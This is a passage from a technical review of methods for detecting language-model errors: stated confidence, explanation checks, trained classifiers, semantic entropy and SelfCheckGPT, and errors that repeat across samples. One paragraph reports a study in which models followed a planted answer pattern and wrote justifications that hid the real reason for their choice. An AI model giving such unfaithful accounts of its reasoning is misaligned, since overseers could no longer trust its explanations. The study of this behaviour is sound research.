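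Gemini's answers with a confidence of 100 were barely more likely to be right than its answers overall, which were 78% accurate, so its stated confidence could do little to identify errors. If the three question sets are pooled, about 65% of its errors and 69% of its correct answers would have a confidence of 100, and its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They averaged over the three sets, so the figures could be compatible if the sets differed widely. Otherwise, at least one figure must be wrong. The AUROC needs to be checked against the individual replies before anyone relies on it.

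### How well stated confidence ranks answers

Across the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas, AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. Stated confidence worked best on professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and worst on formal reasoning, at 0.655. That difference holds for the models as a group, but the data aren't good enough to show on which subjects a particular model's stated confidence works best.

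A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at doubting its errors. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and looked at how its successor did on them:

| Older → newer model | Confident errors by older model | Share the newer model got right | Average change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
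| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |

AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 for Gemma and from 0.708 to 0.798 for Opus. Gemma 4 mostly stopped making the old errors, but its average confidence was still 91 on questions it newly got wrong. Opus 4.5 repeated more of the old errors but was less confident about them. Only the Opus result is evidence that stated confidence had become a better sign of error.

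A model's poor result with one method is weak evidence of how it will do with another. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a separate test that asked them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Their AUROC on that test did not correlate with their AUROC in the atlas. Three Gemma 3 models passed the corrected validity screen on the keep-or-withdraw test, although their stated percentages were close to useless on MMLU. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so format may not fully explain the different results.

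Other parts of the output can also contain a signal that the stated number lacks. Before training Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence, Cacioli tested it on 1,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the entropy of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701. Testing only the stated percentage would therefore have underestimated how much the output revealed about the model's errors.

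Stated confidence may also add little to what is obvious from the situation. Lin and colleagues tested agents that took up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rephrasing the instructions has little effect on stated confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on eleven models. They compared confidences only where the answer's meaning stayed the same. On two of the question sets, SciQ and PopQA, the average standard deviation across prompts was 0.01 to 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True), on a scale from 0 to 1. This steadiness is weak evidence that stated confidence is informative, because a model that nearly always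 writes 95% would also vary little across prompts.

Changing the scale has a larger effect. Dai and Wang measured "metacognitive efficiency", which compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task, where 1 means no loss. All seven models in this comparison had higher efficiency on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0.92 on the longer scale to 0.95 on the shorter one. On a scale of 60 to 100, its efficiency fell to 0.69 because its ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a deliberately unusual scale of 3 to 38, 21% of the replies from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were clearly out of range.

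The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale may come partly from how Dai and Wang measured efficiency. They converted each confidence to a fraction of the scale and counted it as high if it was above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.9, only 10 counts as high on the 0 to 10 scale, while 19 and 20 both count on the 0 to 20 scale, and every number from 91 up counts on the 0 to 100 scale. The model's tendency to give certain round numbers therefore affects how many answers count as high on each scale. Comparing AUROC across scales would avoid this problem.

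Verbal scales can fail altogether. Cacioli also asked the seven small models to rate their confidence using ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy on the trivia questions dropped below 5% for five of them (the paper's abstract says six). Most of these models had answered at least 59% correctly when asked for a percentage. The prompt told them to classify their confidence without any reasoning or explanation, which may have stopped them from answering properly, so the result doesn't rule out verbal scales in general.

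Some prompts are meant to correct overconfidence directly. One in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a warning that the model has been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". If such a warning lowers every stated confidence equally, it can improve calibration but not AUROC. The paper also finds that newer commercial models make judgements more consistent with their stated confidence than older ones do, though consistent judgements can still be wrong.

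### Does the number depend on the answer?

If a model answers G12C in some samples and G12D in others, at most one can be right, so a confidence score that tracks correctness should usually differ between them. Xia and colleagues tested whether scores do this by sampling ten answers to each question and using GPT-4o to group them by meaning. They took the difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups and subtracted the variation within the largest group. The result, which they call sensitivity, is near zero if a change of meaning affects the score no more than a change of phrasing.

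These are the averages over the eleven models for SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which asks about people and things of widely varying fame:

| Measure | SciQ: stated confidence | SciQ: P(True) | PopQA: stated confidence | PopQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

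Replacing an answer with one that had a different meaning changed stated confidence by only a few points more than rephrasing the same answer did. P(True) responded more strongly and ranked answers better, which suggests part of the problem with stated confidence is the written number itself. The models tested here, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, are older than those in the atlas, so newer models may respond more.

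A score with low sensitivity can still have a respectable AUROC. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible, and a score based only on the question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83. Stated confidence may likewise reflect how hard the question seems and little about the particular answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes instead that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed the model is to its choice.

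A sense of difficulty could help with repeated errors. If a model always answers G12D but states 70% because the drug is obscure, when it states 95% for familiar drugs, the lower number is a reason to check the answer even though the samples agree. It wouldn't show that G12D is a worse answer than G12C. A sense of commitment would be least useful on repeated errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is presumably committed to it.

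### What an explanation can add

An explanation gives a reader more to check than a percentage does. Suppose the model writes, "Sotorasib binds to the cysteine at position 12, so its target is G12D." The D in G12D stands for aspartic acid, and cysteine would be C, so the explanation contradicts the answer. A reader who knows these abbreviations can spot the error without looking anything up.

When a question comes with a source text, a program can check whether the text supports the explanation. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested this on GPT-3 and similar models, using questions about short passages. The explanations sometimes misstated the passage or failed to support the model's own answer, and answers with sound explanations were more likely to be right. Ye and Durrett scored the explanations automatically, for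 example by how many of an explanation's words also appeared in the passage, and trained a small model to adjust the language model's confidence using these scores. This improved performance on all three datasets.

Word overlap is a crude check of whether a passage supports an explanation, since "sotorasib does not target G12C" shares nearly every word with a passage that states the opposite. Entailment is a stricter check, which requires that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the explanation. A second language model usually judges this. Both checks use facts from the source text that don't depend on the first model's memory, and a question asked without a source doesn't provide such facts.

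Another approach is to sample several explanations and see whether they lead to the same answer. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, give more weight to explanations that another prompt judges to follow from the question. In simplified form, the confidence in an answer a is

confidence(a) = Σ w(e) p(a | e) / Σ w(e),

where the sums run over the sampled explanations, w(e) is the weight of explanation e, and p(a | e) is the probability of the answer after the model reads e. Take three explanations with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, after which the model gives G12D probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 (invented figures). The weighted confidence in G12D is 0.73, compared with a plain average of 0.60. Becker and Soatto report better AUROC than their baselines across five datasets. In this example, however, the weighting increased confidence in a wrong answer, because the model found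 the mistaken explanations more plausible.

Length and hedging are simpler features. In one of Cacioli's seven models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning, longer reasoning correlated with lower stated confidence (−0.41, or −0.36 after he adjusted for question difficulty). This shows that length and stated confidence share some information, but not that length adds anything when detecting errors. Hedges such as "probably" are also hard to interpret, because developers can train a model to use more or fewer of them without changing what it gets right.

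None of these features helps much if the explanation is coherent and false. A model could write that sotorasib locks the G12D mutant in its inactive state and so stops the tumour from growing. That claim is consistent with the answer, and every sampled explanation might repeat it. In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often shifted towards A on new questions where A was wrong, and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. The experiment shows that a model can produce a plausible argument for an answer it reached in some other way, but the frequencies don't carry over to current systems, because those models are old and the errors were induced on purpose.

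### Classifiers trained on output text

A classifier can combine many of these features, or take the text itself as input, and learn from labelled answers which patterns go with errors. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) altered prompts in several ways, including paraphrasing, and measured how the responses changed. A logistic regression trained on these measurements beat other methods by more than 10% in AUROC in some cases. A classifier trained on one model's responses also worked on other models for the same dataset. This is convenient, but it suggests that the classifier partly learned patterns common to the dataset or to language models in general, rather than patterns specific to one model's uncertainty.

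Xia and colleagues included a classifier trained on whether the model's answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.78 on PopQA, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence, but 0.60 on SciQ, compared with 0.64 for stated confidence. Its sensitivity was 0.07 on both sets, so its scores depended little on which answer the model had given. They also trained a probe that read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer. Its sensitivity was therefore zero, but its AUROC on PopQA was 0.82. The question alone is evidently enough to predict many errors when the people and things asked about vary in fame.

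A stated percentage or P(True) is a signal from the model itself, since either can be used to rank answers without labels. A trained classifier may pick up such a signal, for example by learning that contradictions in an explanation go with errors. But it may also learn from the labels which topics the model gets wrong, as a probe may, so it can flag an answer that shows no sign of doubt.

Researchers could separate these sources by training three classifiers on the same labels: one given only the question, one given the question and answer, and one given the question, answer and explanation. Testing them on topics absent from the training data would limit how much they gain from memorizing subjects. Any improvement of the third classifier over the second would then measure what the explanation contributes. Researchers could also swap in explanations that a different model wrote for the same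 answers. If the third classifier did just as well with those, it would be judging whether the answer can be defended rather than detecting the original model's uncertainty.

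## Sampling experiments: detecting confabulation by disagreement among answers

Sampling methods involve asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers disagree, such as G12D on one run and G12C on the next. They don't require labelled errors, and the simplest ones use only the model's text output, so anyone who can query the model repeatedly can use them.

### Counting votes and checking sentences

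The simplest score is the vote share of the most common answer. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are G12D, three are G12C and one is G12V, another mutation. The vote share of G12D is 0.6, so a developer who wanted at least 0.8 would check the answer before using it.

Vote share ignores how the other votes divide. An answer with six of ten votes scores 0.6 whether the other four votes go to one answer or to four different ones, although the second case looks more like guessing. Counting votes also requires a program to recognise when two answers are the same. That is easy for a letter or a number but hard for a sentence, and two paragraphs can agree on some facts and conflict on others.

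In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored longer texts one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, at temperature zero, then drew 20 more passages on each subject at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, ChatGPT read each of the 20 passages and answered whether it supported the sentence being checked. A yes counted as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average. For example, 15 yeses and five noes would give a score of 0.25.

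Four other versions replace ChatGPT with simpler methods that need less computation. One uses a small model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. Another counts words across the samples and scores each sentence by its rarest word, on the theory that a name or date that appears only once is probably invented.

Human annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 original sentences were at least partly wrong. Manakul and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over thresholds. Random scoring gets an area equal to the share of wrong sentences in the data, so the baseline here is 73, not 50. They also tried the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented.

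| Score | Any error | Serious errors, harder task | Correlation with human ratings of whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| ChatGPT as judge, with text from the real Wikipedia article instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 85.9 |

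Comparing samples worked better than using GPT-3's token probabilities. In a long passage, a low probability often reflects an unusual choice of words, and resampling partly averages this out. On the harder task, however, checking against the real article scored 12 points higher than checking against the 20 samples. Two likely reasons are that comparing samples misses a falsehood they all repeat, and that a true detail looks unsupported when the other samples leave it out.

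The study covers one old model and one kind of text, in which most sentences were wrong.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues compare whole answers by meaning. Their method has three steps.

**Sampling.** The model answers the same question several times, ten in the main experiments, with only the random seed changing. The researchers sampled these answers at temperature 1, but restricted each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong. Semantic entropy is computed from the ten samples, so it is a score for the question and would be the same even if the best attempt matched the least common of the ten answers.

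**Grouping.** Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. In reply to the sotorasib question, "KRAS G12C" entails "KRAS", but "KRAS" doesn't entail "KRAS G12C", so they go into separate groups. A program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new one if it matches none. A language model judges entailment from the answers and the question together, since "Paris" is a claim about France's capital only as a reply to a question about it.

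**Entropy.** When token probabilities are available, the program computes a length-adjusted probability for each sampled answer s with N tokens:

q(s) = exp[(1/N) Σ log p(token)]

Without this adjustment, longer answers would count for less just because they multiply more probabilities together. The share of group g is then

P(g) = Σ q(s) over the answers in g / Σ q(s) over all the sampled answers,

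and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(g) ln P(g), summed over the groups.

When only text is available, the "discrete" version uses P(g) = n(g)/M, where n(g) is the number of answers in group g and M is the total number of samples.

For the ten answers that split six, three and one, the discrete version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Unlike vote share, entropy distinguishes a split into groups of six and four (0.67 nats) from a group of six plus four answers that each differ from all the others (1.23 nats).

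Weighting answers by their token probabilities can change the result. Suppose the length-adjusted probability is 0.5 for each G12D answer, 0.4 for each G12C answer and 0.2 for G12V (invented figures). The groups' shares become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.76 nats. Likely answers count for more in this version because the model gives them more often and each one also has a larger weight.

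### What ten samples can miss

If an alternative answer has probability 0.05, the chance that it appears in none of ten samples is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With five samples, the chance of missing it is 77%. It takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%.

Ten unanimous answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they look. Even if the alternatives had a combined probability of 0.26, about one in twenty sets of ten answers would show no disagreement. Using token probabilities doesn't help, because the formula divides by the total probability of the sampled answers, so a single group always has a share of 1.

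Restricting which tokens can be sampled makes the problem worse. Suppose the answers differ only in one token, with "D" at 0.95 and "C" at 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues' settings keep only the most probable tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability. "D" alone exceeds that, so "C" would never appear, however many answers were sampled.

Extra samples seem to improve average performance very little. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 4, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 78.3 to 76.5. Most of the useful disagreement is presumably large enough to show up in a few answers. Detecting an error takes dozens of samples only when the model's answers nearly always agree.

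### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets:

- TriviaQA, on trivia
- SQuAD, on facts from Wikipedia
- BioASQ, on life sciences
- NQ-Open, from real Google searches
- SVAMP, on elementary arithmetic

The experiments used 400 test questions from each dataset and asked the models for one-sentence answers. They left out the source passages that come with some of the datasets, because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

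Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. Semantic entropy also scored consistently across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. It beat entropy on exact wordings by about 0.10, which is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, since the two scores otherwise use much the same information.

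The comparison with the probe provides less evidence about hidden states. The probe was a logistic regression on one vector, with 400 training questions per set, and it got worse when the test questions came from a different set. It could have lost to semantic entropy because it was weak. Farquhar and colleagues argue instead that a probe can detect every kind of error, so confabulations must make up a large part of the errors for semantic entropy to beat it.

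"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" describes its results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the AUROC counts every wrong answer, including those the model gives consistently. The paper states that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", as with these consistent errors. How much this limitation matters depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent, which an average AUROC doesn't show.

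### Long biographies

A paragraph makes many claims, and resampling it changes more than the facts. One version might describe a person's family where another describes their career, and the two won't entail each other even if both are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke paragraphs into claims and tested each claim separately. For biographies written by GPT-4, the procedure was:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the biography.
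2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, with the biography up to that point in the prompt.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then averages over the six questions.

If more than half the replies to a question were refusals such as "unknown", the program gave that question the maximum entropy.

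The biographies were of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and directly asking whether the claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the 20% most suspect claims were set aside. The sample is small, and claims about the same person aren't independent. Farquhar and colleagues say most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

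They find it interesting that the direct question failed, because it should work very well if models could report what they know. In this test, GPT-4's answers contained a sign of doubt that GPT-4 didn't report when asked.

Some other ways of applying semantic entropy to a single claim lose important information. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 responses and groups them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Entropy over these groups is zero whether all 25 support the claim or all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT, which the paper tests on the same responses, doesn't have this problem because its score depends on whether the responses support or contradict the claim.

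### Later tests

Newer benchmarks give semantic entropy much lower marks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open-weight models, using the same five samples per question for every sampling method. These are average AUROCs for the question-answering sets:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
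| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer are, so it needs no extra samples. It beat semantic entropy on all four models. Farquhar and colleagues didn't include it among their baselines, so we can't tell from their 2024 results whether it would have beaten semantic entropy there too.

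The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the lower scores. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and used a different entailment model, because the usual one didn't run on their system. They also included multiple-choice questions. For SelfCheckGPT, their program replaced a bare letter with the text of the option before comparing answers, but they don't describe doing this for semantic entropy. Letters such as "A" and "C" contain little information that an entailment model can use to compare answers. The newer models may also repeat more of their errors across samples, which would lower the AUROC even with perfect grouping.

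The mathematics results suggest that the grouping is part of the problem. On two sets of school problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while a simple measure of how many words the samples had in common scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on the same samples. The answers therefore contained a sign of error that semantic entropy did not capture, possibly because the models wrote out their working. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and an entailment model may label neither as implying the other.

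*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three subject areas, with five samples per question. Agreement between claims in different samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy should be higher for wrong answers, but it tended to be higher for correct ones. Pooling the subject areas could produce this reversal, because the share of wrong answers varied 37-fold between them. If the area with the most errors also had the most uniform answers, a score could work within each area and still fail on the pooled data.

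Neither benchmark includes a leading 2026 model, and HalluScan is small, but they cast doubt on whether a new user should expect the 0.790. Disagreement between samples still predicts errors better than chance in most of these tests. The claim that semantic entropy is the best way to measure that disagreement has weaker support. Semantic entropy's performance depends heavily on the form of the answers and the program that groups them.

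### When the answers differ and nothing is wrong

Samples can also disagree because a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a KRAS mutation found in cancer might say G12C five times, G12D three times and G12V twice. All ten answers are correct, but their entropy is 1.03 nats, higher than the 0.90 in the earlier example, where most answers were wrong.

An ambiguous question has the same effect. The answer to "What does sotorasib target?" could be a protein, a mutation or a type of cancer, and a model that can supply all three correctly could give different answers across samples. High entropy shows that the question has no single settled answer, but the user can't tell from it whether to distrust the model or reword the question.

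Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the subject itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't separate the two. Entropy alone can't separate them, because it doesn't reflect the content of the answers. It could help to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether G12C and G12D can both be right.

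Standard tests probably understate this problem. Most of their questions are meant to have one answer, and the grader may mark a valid alternative wrong if it isn't in the reference list. High entropy on that question then counts as a success for the detector when it is a false alarm.

On news summaries, an open-ended task, semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56 in Li and colleagues' tests, close to guessing. Two accurate summaries can include different facts, and then neither entails the other. This can't fully explain the low scores, though, because every detector did fairly badly on summaries, and the best reached only about 0.70.

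### Temperature and grouping errors

Temperature affects how often alternative answers appear in the samples. Suppose again that an answer depends on one token, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 1 and no restriction on the draws. At temperature 0.5, the alternative's probability falls to 0.003, and the chance that it appears in none of ten samples is 97%. At temperature 2, its probability rises to 0.19, and that chance falls to 13%. But a higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common in answers the model would otherwise get right, so some of the extra disagreement is noise.

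Farquhar and colleagues report that their method wasn't very sensitive to sampling details. Temperature 1 is the usual choice, although Cherif used 0.7. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have a fixed temperature that customers can't adjust. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes the more drastic option of training the model to give more varied answers, so that detectors have more disagreement to measure.

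*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable because small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of its answers. Counting answers instead of using their probabilities wouldn't fully avoid this problem, since the same probabilities determine how often the model gives each answer.

Grouping answers too finely causes false alarms, while grouping them too coarsely hides real disagreement. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although the answers are compatible and the question only needed the year. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case of overly coarse grouping, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same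 answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. A program that merged G12C with G12D would report zero entropy for the sotorasib question no matter how many samples gave each answer.

The order of the answers can matter too. The program compares each new answer with only one member of a group, which is safe if A matching B and B matching C means that A also matches C. A model's judgements don't always follow this rule, and when they don't, the number of groups can depend on which answer came first. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to judge single sentences because it agreed well with human raters, and they advise users to check examples from their own application.

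### Languages with less training data

Models are less accurate in languages that are rarer in their training data, and their samples in those languages might be too erratic to be useful. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in five languages in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* To group answers across languages, they replaced the entailment check with a measure of similarity between the answers' multilingual embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers.

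They report how many times larger the change in accuracy was than the change in AUROC. Working back from that ratio gives these averages for questions about capitals:

| Language | Accuracy | Change in semantic entropy's AUROC from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | – |
| German | 64% | 7 points |
| Hindi | 32% | 12 points |
| Bengali | 28% | 10 points |
| Urdu | 26% | 12 points |

The ratio gives the size of each change but not its direction. On questions about official languages, the AUROC moved by only one or two points on average, even though accuracy was 31% in Bengali and 81% in English. Disagreement among samples therefore remained about as useful for ranking answers even when most of them were wrong.

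The true change may differ somewhat, because the test marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer exactly. In hand checks, this rule misgraded roughly one in five German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu answers about capital cities, mostly by rejecting correct answers with a different spelling. Using 15 or 20 samples instead of ten made almost no difference.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, using labelled examples in the test language, did better than both sampling methods in every language. They did much worse when trained only on English. Semantic entropy needs no labels, which is an advantage in languages where nobody has collected them.

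### Cost

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, and suggest that about five samples are enough. Part of that computation goes to comparing the answers. With ten answers, the program compares nine pairs if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each pair may need an entailment check in both directions.

Checking longer texts takes far more computation. SelfCheckGPT's passages had about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to the judge, in addition to generating the samples. The biography procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography of seven claims. A model that reasons at length before answering must also do so for every sample.

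Whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation depends on the alternatives. In Li and colleagues' tests, perplexity took less computation and worked better for question answering, but it requires token probabilities, which many closed models no longer provide. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy and reports matching the performance of other estimates with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, which removes the need for repeated samples but requires access to those states.

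## Studies of repeated errors: wrong answers on which the samples agree

Repeated errors limit sampling methods more when they are common and when nothing else in the output distinguishes them from correct answers.

### Errors sorted by agreement

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) put questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and drew three answers to each question. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, generate one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill in its tokens over many steps.

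The study counts a question as an error if none of the three answers contains the correct one. An error is repeated ("ghost" in the paper) if at least two of the three answers match, and varying ("flickering") if all three differ. For example, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when his sport is football. Asked who composed "The Mission", it gave three different wrong answers.

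The researchers scored each question by the share of answer pairs that disagreed, then tested how well this score separated errors from questions the model got right. Across the twelve combinations of model and question set, the AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and from 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones.

The lowest values are partly due to the study's scoring rule, which counts a model as right if at least one of its three answers is correct. A model that answered G12D twice and G12C once would therefore count as right about sotorasib. This means the "right" group includes some questions on which Farquhar and colleagues would say the model confabulates. Those questions get a higher error score than a unanimous mistake because their answers disagree.

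### One average, two kinds of error

If two kinds of error face the same set of right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. On TriviaQA, 77.4% of LLaDA's errors were repeated, so

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61.

The score was close to guessing on three-quarters of the errors and close to perfect on the rest, a difference that the 0.61 alone does not show.

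The same calculation for Dream, which answered 200 of LLaDA's 1,000 TriviaQA questions, gives a very different average:

| Model | Share of errors that repeat | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.61 |
| Dream | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

The score did no better on Dream's repeated errors and did worse on its varying ones, but its overall AUROC was 0.16 higher because fewer of Dream's errors repeat. A detector can therefore appear to improve or decline from one model to the next when only the mix of errors has changed. This could be one reason semantic entropy scored lower on the newer models in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but nobody has split those errors into repeated and varying ones.

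### Why the gap is partly circular

The AUROC of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks. When all three answers differ, every pair disagrees, so the question gets the maximum score of 1. A varying error therefore never scores lower than a right answer, though it can tie with one. The 0.963 shows little more than that about 7% of the questions LLaDA answered correctly also got three different answers.

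Because the statistic that defines the two groups had a correlation of between −0.94 and −1.00 with the score they tested, Darshan and colleagues treat the raw gap as a description of agreement scores, not as independent evidence. They then kept the groups fixed and scored the errors with two measures of the models' whole responses instead of the short answers. The lexical measure is the average difference between the content words of two responses, and the semantic measure is the average distance between their embeddings. Varying errors were still easier to detect in all twelve settings, but the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 on the lexical measure and 0.08–0.26 on the semantic one.

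Even these measures aren't fully independent, since two responses that give the same answer will share some words. For LLaDA, the researchers also drew 18 responses to each of 50 questions per set, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap was about 0.3 on TriviaQA but only 0.07 (lexical) and 0.02 (semantic) on PopQA. Some circularity remains even with this split, because a question selected for low variation in nine responses will also tend to vary little in the next nine.

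The strictest test used a classifier trained on single responses, with no comparison between them. For each response, the classifier used the diffusion model's confidence in each token and when the model settled on it while filling in the answer. It still detected LLaDA's varying errors better than its repeated ones, by 0.09 to 0.12. Dream's gap was in the same direction on all three sets but was statistically significant only on PopQA. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

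The AUROC on repeated errors is a better measure than the gap of whether the output contains a sign of error. On LLaDA's repeated errors from PopQA, comparing short answers gave 0.52 and comparing the meaning of whole responses gave 0.81, so the responses evidently contained a sign of error that counting matching answers missed. The 0.81 was the best result of the twelve, and the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The classifier reached 0.60 to 0.79, but it needs labelled errors and access to the diffusion process as it runs.

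### How many errors repeat

The share of errors that repeated was 59% to 77% for LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and 16% to 30% for Dream. These figures depend heavily on the rule for matching answers. The main analysis compared the words in short answers. When the researchers instead required the first sentences of two responses to entail each other, as semantic entropy does, the range across all four models fell to between 7% and 56%. LLaDA's share on PopQA dropped from 65% to 20%.

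Darshan and colleagues write that the models kept the same order under both rules, but in their figures for PopQA, LLaDA went from the highest share to the third highest. Dream had the lowest share throughout.

The study also uses only three samples, and sorting LLaDA's errors with 18 responses instead gave the same result in only about 79% of cases. And a repeated "error" can be a refusal. Llama responded three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and that it couldn't determine which one the question meant. The study counts this as a repeated error, even though the doubt is in the text.

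### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

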